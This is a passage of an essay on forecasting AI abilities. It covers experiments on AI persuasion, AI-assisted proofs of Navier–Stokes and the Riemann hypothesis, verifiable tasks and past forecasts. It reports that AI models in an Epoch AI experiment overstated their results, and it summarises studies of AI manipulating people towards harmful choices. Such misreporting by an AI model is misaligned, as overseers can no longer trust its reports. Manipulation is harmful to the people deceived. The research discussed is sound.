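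The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. This is good evidence, but not proof, that the number of claims explains much of the AI's advantage. Slowing the AI also made participants enjoy the conversation less and feel less understood, and either change could have made it less persuasive.

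Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. When more of the claims were inaccurate, participants were hardly more likely to say that their partner had lied or made things up.

Persuading strangers by text turns out to reward speed as chess does, although Narayanan and Kapoor thought that few real-world tasks do. They could fairly object to the rules set by Hackenburg and colleagues, who disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could use AI-written text and didn't let the human persuaders type while waiting for a reply. A real campaign could give its staff hundreds of prepared messages full of facts. Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind trained people with simple tools like these, who might close much of the gap with AI.

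Whether AI beat the humans "under the same conditions" therefore depends on whether those conditions include words per minute. The AI won easily when both had the same listeners, topics and chat window, but it was no better than a well-coached debater when it also had to match the human's words per minute. The first comparison matters more for anyone worried about AI in politics, because campaigns would not slow the AI down.

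The result overturns the view that humans are as persuasive as anything can be in text conversations with strangers. It fits the earlier point that evolution could not have tested persuaders with a machine's advantages. The experiments did not test persuasion in person, where canvassers usually work, or with friends who trust the persuader, and people may do better in those settings.

### Raising money

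In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, participants gave about 7p more after talking to a canvasser and 21p more after talking to Claude Opus 4.6, an increase more than three times as large. Clark's newsletter about AI research, *Import AI 462*, gives the difference between the two as 10.8p instead of 14.7p, based on the June version of the paper.

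The canvassers' expertise may have helped them less than it seems. Between 2016 and 2023, AppcoUK's donors gave an average of about £36.50 each. The participants had a text conversation rather than a meeting, and were deciding what to do with £1 they had just received.

The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, leaving the AI only 1.5 points ahead. When participants in the fundraising experiment received a new £1 after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on how much they gave. One conversation with an AI is therefore unlikely to permanently change someone's politics, though nobody has yet measured the effect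 of a hundred conversations.

### What makes an AI more persuasive

Some of the same researchers had already run a larger study of what makes AI persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. They varied the models' size, their instructions, the information they had about the listener and their *post-training*, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text.

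| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, similar in size but with different post-training | 3.50 |
| Choosing the reply that a second model predicts will persuade best (open models) | 2.32 |
| The same method with leading commercial models | 0.63 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
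| Giving the model information about the listener | 0.43 |

Persuasiveness keeps rising with model size, but each further gain of 1.59 points takes ten times as much computing power. Hackenburg and colleagues put the effect of the leading models of early 2025 at 10.6 points. At that rate, doubling the effect through size alone would take almost five million times as much computing power. Post-training gave the newer GPT-4o more than twice the gain expected from a tenfold increase in size.

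Knowing about the listener helped only a little, which counts against Alexander's idea that a machine could find the right approach for each person. If people needed very different approaches, this information should have helped a lot. But the models knew only a few facts, such as the person's age, party and reasons for their opinion. A system that had talked to someone every day for a year would know much more about them.

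The researchers also estimated that an AI using the best combination of everything they had tested would have a persuasive effect of 15.9 points on average, and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average AI in the study. The newer models in the 2026 contest averaged 13.9 points. This comparison gives no sign that persuasiveness is growing explosively, but it is only weak evidence because the two studies used different issues.

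An earlier experiment seemed to find a much lower ceiling. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, showed 25,982 people short political messages written by 24 language models. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size, and their small advantage seemed to come from staying on topic and making sense. According to a summary by Bocconi University, the average effect was 5.77 points, about the same as for messages written by people, and models with ten times as many parameters might add less than one point.

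That ceiling applied to a single message. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. A forecaster in 2024 who assumed the ceiling applied to all persuasion would have set it too low.

Text conversations may now be approaching a limit on how much they can persuade. Six AI messages of 294 words each take a typical reader about seven minutes, half the length of the average conversation in the 2026 contest. Doubling the length of the messages would leave participants time for little except reading. Tripling the number of claims, from 12 to 37, was worth only about four points. Further large gains would probably have to come from better arguments, longer relationships, or speech and video.

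### Acting against one's own interests

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an online reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, calls their predictions about forecasting and persuasion "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". The claim is half right about persuasion. The 2026 contest shows that people are not close to the limit of persuasiveness in text conversations, but their prediction in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay was about persuading people to act against their own interests.

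A participant who changes an opinion on a questionnaire gives up nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor had objected to an earlier experiment in which an AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity voluntarily. The same objection applies to a gift of up to £1 to Save the Children.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the AI mostly got people to act on their existing views.

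The petition study also suggests that opinion experiments may be a poor guide to behaviour. The AI models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Telling the AI to argue with facts was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. But the study compared only 15 combinations of models and conversation types in one experiment and eight strategies in the other, so it could have missed a moderate link between changing opinions and getting signatures.

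It also offers a small test of the argument from composition. One of the eight strategies let the AI use all the others, such as appealing to emotion or helping people plan exactly when to act. This combined strategy was the most effective, at 23.7 points, compared with 21.2 for the best single technique. Combining skills helped, but the combined effect was far smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

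A few experiments have come closer to testing self-interest. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues paid people for correct quiz answers while a human or an AI tried to steer them towards right or wrong ones. Anyone who accepted bad advice lost money. The human persuaders earned more when they succeeded, which makes the contest fairer than one against unpaid volunteers.

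*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 233 people rated four possible responses to a problem before and after talking to an AI. Those who talked to a manipulative AI shifted their ratings towards the harmful options. But the scenarios were prepared for the study, and the ratings had no real consequences for anyone.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured how telling a model to manipulate people affected their choices about real money. The instruction clearly affected whether participants invested a bonus, but it had no clear effect on their money choices in conversations about public policy or health. This suggests that success at manipulation in one area may not carry over to another.

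These experiments mostly concern people who don't realise that they are acting against their interests. Fraudsters already get some people to do this, and a machine that invents facts quickly could well succeed more often. Getting people to do something they know will harm them is a different task. Narayanan and Kapoor's wording could cover either, so a fair test of their prediction would have to specify which.

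### Could a machine persuade almost anyone?

*Slightly super persuasion will do* argues that existing AI can already "hack" people, because some users have damaged their lives after becoming convinced that a chatbot loved them or had revealed a great truth. These cases matter because the harm is real and no ethical experiment could produce it, but they are weak evidence about people in general. The paper estimates that AI companies can reach almost a billion people through their chatbots. If one in 100,000 of those people became dangerously deluded, there would be about 10,000 cases even though almost everyone had resisted. Some of the 10,000 might also have become deluded without AI.

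Researchers could learn more by paying people to resist persuasion. They could give each participant £20 and explain that they would lose it if they pressed a button, and that the persuader's only aim was to make them press it. Participants would know the stakes and could lose no more than the £20. Trained humans with prepared messages would try to persuade the same participants as the AI. If the AI got many more people to press the button than the trained humans did, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would be wrong even on the stricter reading.

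Repeating the experiment with £5, £20 and £100 would show how quickly people's resistance grows as the sum rises. A success rate that fell from 30% to 10% to 1% would be strong evidence against the idea that a machine could get almost anyone to do almost anything. If the rate stayed near 30%, we would have much more reason to worry about larger sums.

AI would probably win the £20 contest, with perhaps a 70% chance, because it has already beaten experts at changing opinions and raising money. There is probably less than a 2% chance that any system could use conversation alone to get nine out of ten adults to knowingly give up a month's pay. No human has come close to this, and even the best AI in the experiments failed to win over about half of the people who disagreed with it on questions where they had nothing to lose by changing their minds.

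Researchers could also test persuasion that benefits the listener, such as getting smokers to quit. Many smokers want to quit but fail, so success would show that an AI can change behaviour that is hard to change, though not that it can override what people want.

The most informative experiment might be to try a series of persuaders with different styles, sending each one only to the people who had refused all the earlier ones. If each persuaded a tenth of the people who remained, 20 persuaders would win over 88% of people in total, and Alexander's argument would look strong. If the second and third persuaded almost nobody, the sceptics would be right that the limit is set by the listener.

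## Discoveries in mathematics and science

A single AI discovery in mathematics or science is enough to show that a previously undemonstrated task is possible, but it doesn't show how often AI succeeds at such tasks. Companies announce the problems that their systems solve and seldom list the ones they failed to solve, so nobody can work out a success rate.

### Protein structure

Biologists had a partial existence proof for predicting the shapes of proteins. Around 1960 Christian Anfinsen unfolded an enzyme with chemicals, removed the chemicals and found that the enzyme became active again. Its chain of amino acids therefore contained enough information to determine its shape. Many proteins also fold in less than a second.

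In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that this speed is surprising. In a common version of his argument, each of 100 links in a chain can take three positions, which gives 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. Trying them all at 10¹³ shapes a second would take about 10²⁷ years, so a protein must reach its final shape by a route that avoids nearly all the other possible shapes.

A short route to the folded shape therefore existed, but it wasn't clear that a computer could follow it. A direct simulation advances about two femtoseconds (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds) per step, so simulating a thousandth of a second of folding takes 500 billion steps, each of which requires calculating the forces on thousands of atoms. In the 1990s computer scientists also proved that finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-hard, even in a simplified model where the chain lies on a grid. That proof was weak evidence about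 real proteins, because it concerns the hardest possible chains and living things mostly use chains that fold reliably.

In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 system predicted most protein shapes about as accurately as laboratories measure them. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) explain how it works in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. The system searches databases for related proteins in other species and looks for positions that tend to change together, rather than simulating folding. If mutations at position 20 often accompany mutations at position 75, the two amino acids probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit the other. A neural network, trained on shapes that biologists had already measured, uses these patterns to predict the position of each atom.

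The test was a contest called CASP, whose organisers hand out the sequences of proteins before anyone has published their shapes. AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers consider a score of about 90 comparable to a laboratory measurement. Its median error in placing the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström (10⁻¹⁰ metres), compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

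DeepMind's engineers designed AlphaFold 2, but they relied on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over half a century. The system also uses the sequences of evolutionarily related proteins, and it is much less accurate when few relatives are known. It showed that a computer can predict a protein's shape with the help of this evolutionary data, which is a narrower achievement than predicting the shape from physics alone.

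### Hassabis's conjecture

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, made a much broader claim in his Nobel lecture. He conjectured that learning algorithms on non-quantum computers can efficiently discover and model any pattern found in nature. His reason is that natural things have survived some kind of selection. Organisms whose proteins folded unreliably tended to die out, and today's mountains and planetary orbits have survived long periods of erosion and collision. Hassabis thinks this history leaves regularities that a neural network can learn. The product of two large random primes has no such history, so he doesn't expect learning to help much with factoring it.

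If Hassabis is right, a process that happens reliably in nature would be good evidence that a computer could predict its result, even if no brain had ever predicted it. Forecasters would then have far more existence proofs than they thought.

One difficulty is that it's unclear what counts as a "pattern". AI models have efficiently learned how the atmosphere usually behaves, but they can't forecast the weather it will produce on a day 30 days ahead. Hassabis could answer that the details of one day's weather aren't a pattern. In that case, someone forecasting AI needs a way to tell which details belong to a pattern before anyone has tried to predict them.

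Another objection comes from the unlearnable cryptographic functions that Guerzhoy mentions. The computer chips that run these functions are made of atoms and obey the same physics as proteins. Hassabis can exclude the chips by limiting "nature" to things that people haven't designed, but he then needs evidence that no natural process behaves like a cryptographic function.

His better answer to the objection that nature contains NP-hard problems is that physical systems often fail to solve them too. When molten glass cools, its atoms get stuck in a disorderly arrangement instead of forming the crystal with the lowest energy. A computer doesn't need to find that crystal to predict the glass. This answer doesn't cover electrons, which follow the equations of quantum mechanics whether or not any classical computer can solve those equations accurately.

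AlphaFold supports a weaker version of the conjecture, that machine learning may find a shortcut theorists had not found where nature repeats similar cases and people have recorded many thousands of the answers. Neither version applies to theorems, because no natural process other than the work of mathematicians produces proofs for a machine to learn from.

### A fluid that breaks down

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids:

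∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u** · ∇)**u** = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²**u** + **f**

Here **u** is the fluid's velocity, *p* is its pressure, *ν* measures its viscosity (how thick it is) and **f** is any outside force, such as a propeller. Another equation keeps the density constant. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop a *singularity*, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. No real fluid could have provided an example, because real fluids consist of molecules and can't move infinitely fast. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* quotes Diego Córdoba as saying that nobody believed ten years ago that these equations had a singularity.

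On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can speed up without limit when a smooth force acts on it. The difficulty is keeping the force smooth. One can choose a flow that speeds up without limit and calculate the force it needs from the equations, but that force will normally become infinite too. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a vortex that spirals inward as it grows longer and thinner. Its acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms all become enormous, but they cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth.

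Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the general approach. They built singular flows for related equations from an infinite series of smooth layers, but the combined force was too rough to meet the problem's conditions. According to Scientific American, most experts had left the force out of the problem because they assumed it didn't affect whether the equations broke down.

OpenAI's effort began on 1 September, when staff heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. They set a new internal model to work on all the open problems. Since nobody knew whether a singularity existed, they told some groups of AI agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. About 100 agents first solved a related problem for fluids without viscosity,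 in around 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other prize problems, gave them this solution, and used OpenAI's Codex software to pass useful ideas between groups.

A group of roughly 10,000 agents reached the Navier–Stokes proof 88 hours after the effort started. If all of them had worked the whole time, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. Another model took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computing cost several million dollars.

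### The dispute over credit

Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found singularities in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. They had extended Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method to smooth forces with the help of several AI models, including OpenAI's. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about their progress and then used the same method on the full problem.

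Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that Bubeck denied OpenAI had used the pair's prompts or proofs. He said that OpenAI's model had solved its own version of the Euler problem, which has no outside force, by completely different means. The Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI accepts that the pair were first to get their result on the Euler equations with a force. It also says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration warning that competition between AI companies could damage the subject.

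The dispute matters to forecasters because it affects how much of the discovery the agents made. The agents certainly could build on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published work, and people chose which problems and ideas to pursue. The case shows that AI agents can finish a difficult proof once mathematicians have found a promising approach. It is weaker evidence that the agents would have found the approach themselves.

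Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved the Navier–Stokes problem, although they had an unverified proof for an easier version. OpenAI's staff nevertheless devoted computing power to the prize problems, partly because the rumour made them think someone had shown that two were within reach. An apparent existence proof can lead to earlier success by persuading people to try, even if it is false and offers no technical help.

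A mistaken belief that something is impossible can hinder its discovery. In 2026, AI discovered a mathematical object that people had failed to find, according to Quanta Magazine. Arguably, they failed partly because an influential 1996 paper had asserted that the object couldn't exist. Mathematicians now think the paper was wrong.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to *x* differs from a standard estimate by at most an amount that grows only slightly faster than √*x*. For example, about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ primes are smaller than 10²⁰, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate of that number is wrong by less than 2 × 10¹⁰, or about one part in 100 million.

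In August 2026 a research version of Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but Anthropic reported that the model had improved a related result in the attempt. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than it had been a week earlier. In October OpenAI released a proof of the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, which limits the error in estimating the number of primes up to *x* to some fixed power of *x* less than 1, though not to the square root. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao called this the biggest advance on the subject in 50 years.

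Alpöge announced his proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of the work at length. The account covers about six weeks, starting with an idea from OpenAI's October release and ending on 16 November.

The proof descends from an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who worked on a version of the hypothesis for a simpler number system. Stepanov's method limits how many points of a certain kind there can be. In its simplest form, the mathematician constructs a polynomial of degree *D* that is zero at all *N* points, with each zero repeated *m* times, as *x*³ has a triple zero at *x* = 0. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats, so

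*N* × *m* ≤ *D*, and therefore *N* ≤ *D*/*m*

More repeats give a tighter limit. But mathematicians recognise repeated zeros by differentiating, and nobody has an obvious way to differentiate whole numbers.

Alpöge found a simplified setting in which two different ideas could work together, and guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude worked out much of the rest. To replace the repeated zeros, it used a chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. It suggested a chain of √*X* lifts for a sum over the numbers up to *X*. Alpöge singles this out as the line that would astonish other mathematicians. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

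The discovery therefore shows what an expert and an AI model can do together. Nobody knows whether Claude would have found the proof without Alpöge, or with a user who knew less number theory. Its failure in August is some evidence that his guidance mattered, but neither of them had OpenAI's October results then, and the model may have been weaker.

### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, more than anyone could read. The Lean and Mathlib communities spent the next day checking it. They confirmed that the statement of the hypothesis was the one experts had already approved for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and two separate programs confirmed that the final theorem was exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the files without errors, and several independently written checkers accepted every step. Two of these checkers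 have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. The Lean FRO, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the result.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. It passed the same kinds of checks.

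According to news reports, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo on the same day. Masullo had worked without AI on the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the original to a family of related functions. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that within hours, Vakil said readers using several AI models had found problems in the draft. The manuscript is 940 pages long, and Mowshowitz reports that Masullo considers it far from ready. Alpöge's Lean files also prove the generalised hypothesis, at least for Dirichlet *L*-functions. No one has yet solved the problem without AI, but if Masullo repairs his draft, it will show that a person could have.

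### Proof and understanding

In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying of the hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". When Alpöge had AI write the argument in ordinary mathematical language, the result was more than 250,000 pages long.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be something people can share and understand. By that definition, Alpöge and Claude haven't yet proved the hypothesis. The checks in Lean have established that the hypothesis is true, regardless of how proof is defined. But the definition does identify a different task that mathematicians also care about, explaining why a theorem holds.

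People have shown that they can do that task, since mathematicians regularly explain difficult proofs to one another. It remains unfinished for this theorem. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements in classical language but doesn't fully prove any of them. However, the guide took only two days to produce, and the precedent from October is encouraging. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had unpacked that earlier proof within weeks.

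### Where AI failed at what people had done

Two tests from 2026 suggest that AI does not have to match ordinary researchers before it solves problems that all of them had failed to solve. A forecaster who relied on existence proofs alone would have expected AI to match ordinary researchers first.

In October, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* described an experiment in which AI models tried to invent a method for training AI. Human researchers had recently found one, so the task was clearly possible, and the two models in the main test had not seen it. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models that already knew about the human method did better but still fell short of it, so having the right idea was evidently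 only part of the difficulty.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original researchers judged the results and rejected both. Two questions are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the study shows that agents can carry out the steps of a research project and still produce work that experts won't accept.

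Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which dated from 1939. The conjecture concerned formulas that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. It implied that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero, formulas of the same kind can always reverse the process. Fable 5 found formulas that meet this condition but can't be reversed in this way. The model had therefore helped with a task that nobody had ever done, even though it failed at one that people had done recently.

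### Verifiable tasks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. A *verifiable task* is one whose answer someone can check easily and reliably, such as a formal proof. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is particularly simple to check. A mathematician can multiply out the determinant and confirm that two different lists of numbers give the same result.

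Cheap checks allow many attempts. If each attempt has a probability *s* of being right, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts is right is

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

When *s* is 1 in 10,000, 100 attempts give a 1% chance of success and 30,000 give a 95% chance. Someone also has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. If the check wrongly accepts a fraction *f* of wrong answers, then

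share of accepted answers that are right = *s* / [*s* + *f*(1 − *s*)]

If *f* is 1%, only about 1% of the accepted answers are right, but if *f* is one in a billion, almost all of them are. Developers can also use a reliable check to train a model, by rewarding it whenever its answer passes.

Mathematics without formal checking shows what happens when *f* is too high. In early 2026 a team of mathematicians ran First Proof, a test with ten *lemmas* (small theorems used to prove larger ones) that they had proved but not yet released. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) reports that systems from OpenAI and Google together solved perhaps eight, at least in part. They also produced thousands of pages of wrong arguments, with errors hidden in long calculations. Experts found the answers hard to judge and disagreed about one of them. A few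 months later, AI systems were writing their proofs in Lean. Anthropic reports that Claude took 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved by conventional means in 1995.

| Task | Had people done it? | Check | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle the Jacobian conjecture | No | Algebra | Disproved, with an expert |
| Settle the Navier–Stokes problem | No | Lean | Solved, building on human work |
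| Prove the Riemann hypothesis | No | Lean | Proved, with an expert |
| Write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean | Proved, but not fully in Lean | Lean | Done in 11 days |
| Prove the ten First Proof lemmas | Yes | Experts reading | Perhaps eight solved, among many wrong proofs |
| Match a recent training method | Yes | Costly experiments | 15% and 2% of the gain |
| Answer two open-ended research questions | Yes | Experts' judgement | Both rejected |

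In these cases, the type of check predicts the result better than whether people had already done the task. The comparison is far from fair, though, because Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues chose their tasks in advance and published the failures, while the mathematical results became known because they succeeded. OpenAI also spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes, with a model more capable than any available to the public, while Epoch AI's models had budgets of thousands. Fable 5's mixed record is better evidence because the successes and failures come from the same model, but Alpöge is a skilled mathematician who had a colleague's help in choosing the problem.

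Verifiability didn't guarantee success even within OpenAI's September effort. A computer can check a formal proof of any Millennium Prize Problem equally well, but the agents solved one of the six that were open. This isn't evidence that the other five were beyond the system, because the staff soon moved agents away from them. Still, nobody could have predicted from the type of check which problem the agents would solve first.

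Epoch AI's task also falls between the two categories. Anyone can measure how much a training method improves a model, so the answer is checkable, but each measurement takes computing time, and chance differences between runs can hide a small gain. A model limited to 100 experiments can't try thousands of candidates, as a Lean prover can when it searches for the next step in a proof. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything that people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. Epoch AI's result suggests that the computing time each test takes will affect how soon that happens. The result doesn't rule it out, since shorter experiments or more total computing time would allow more attempts.

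### Results from the laboratory

Laboratory work offers a further test because its checks vary so much in cost and reliability. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery*, Stokes and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on about 2,300 molecules they had tested against the bacterium *E. coli*. The network ranked some 6,000 other compounds, most of them drugs or candidate drugs for other diseases. When the researchers tested the 99 most promising compounds, 51 stopped the bacteria from growing, compared with only two of the 63 that ranked lowest. One of the successful compounds, which they named halicin, had a structure unlike that of conventional antibiotics and cured infections in mice.

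Moulds make antibiotics, so people already knew they were possible, but nobody had shown that this molecule was one. Testing it on a dish of bacteria gave a clear result within about a day, so the case fits the idea that AI does well where results can be checked quickly and easily. That test can't show whether a drug is safe and effective in people, which still takes years of clinical trials, however well the molecules are ranked.

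A robotic laboratory in California provides the opposite case. Szymanski and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported that the laboratory had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days. Software chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and software then identified the products from how they scattered X-rays. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the X-ray data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none of the materials was new. A common mistake was to identify a known compound, in which two metals occupy the same positions at random, as a new one in which they alternate in a regular order. The two can scatter X-rays in very similar ways.

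The laboratory's check was fast and cheap, but its *f* was too high. A forecaster who classified materials discovery as verifiable because a machine can measure the product would have been misled. Chemists could lower *f* with more careful measurements, but these take longer, so the robots could try fewer compounds.

Weather forecasting shows another limit of using verifiability to predict AI progress. Few predictions are easier to check, because the outcome is known on a set date, and decades of records provide millions of past outcomes to learn from. Yet AI has extended everyday forecasts of surface weather by only about a day, and easy verification doesn't make up for missing measurements.

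## How dated forecasts have fared

People put dates or probabilities on several of these achievements before they happened. Their forecasts give a rough test of whether it helps forecasters to know that a natural system can already do a task.

The most useful set of dated forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers every month. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 of these experts answered questions in August and September 2025, including one about the Millennium Prize Problems. The institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics from 169 superforecasters and experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the 38 of the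 tournament's 172 questions that now have answers.

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 when each of 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. By June 2026, seventeen people had answered a stricter Metaculus question about the Millennium problems, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024).

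Some individuals also made forecasts specific enough to check. The Forecasting Research Institute compared two forecasts, both from a 2025 podcast, of when AI would match the best human forecasters. Nate Silver, who built a well-known election model, said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds answered much the same question in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* by extending the trend on ForecastBench. In October 2023 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote that he expected superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes two chess forecasts by David Levy, an International Master.

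Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road the following year. For physical work, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the panel's forecasts for driverless taxis.

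| Forecaster and date | Question | Demonstrated at the time? | Forecast | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2025 | Will AI "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem? | No | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Proofs of two problems, but no official ruling |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | When will an AI "operating independently" settle a Millennium problem and have the result published in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal? | No | Median of December 2035 | Open |
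| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | When could AI take a list of long-unsolved mathematical problems and solve one "without more input from humans"? | No | 50% by 2050 | Done, but with some human direction |
| Levy, 1996 | What will the score be when Garry Kasparov plays the computer Deep Blue? | No | 6–0 to Kasparov | Kasparov won 4–2, then lost in 1997 |
| Altman, 2023 | Will superhuman persuasion come well before superhuman general intelligence? | No | Yes, with no date | AI beat experts in text conversations |
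| Tournament, 2022 | When will AI win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad? | Yes | By 2025: 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Gold standard reached in July 2025 |
| Silver and Cowen, 2025 | When will AI match top human forecasters? | Yes | 10–15 years (Silver), 1–2 years (Cowen) | Statistical ties in two contests |
| Bastani and colleagues, early 2026 | When will AI match superforecasters on ForecastBench? | Yes | November 2026 | Likely parity in July 2026 |
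| Levy, 1968 | Will a computer beat Levy at chess within ten years? | Yes | No | He won the bet in 1978 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | When could AI install the electrical wiring in a new home without further human input? | Yes | 50% by 2040 | Electricians still do it |
| Murphy and colleagues, 2025 | What share of US ride-hailing trips will be in cars that drive themselves? | Yes | 20% in 2030 | Not yet due; 0.27% in late 2024 |
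| Musk, 2019 | When will Tesla have over a million driverless taxis? | Yes | 2020 | Missed |
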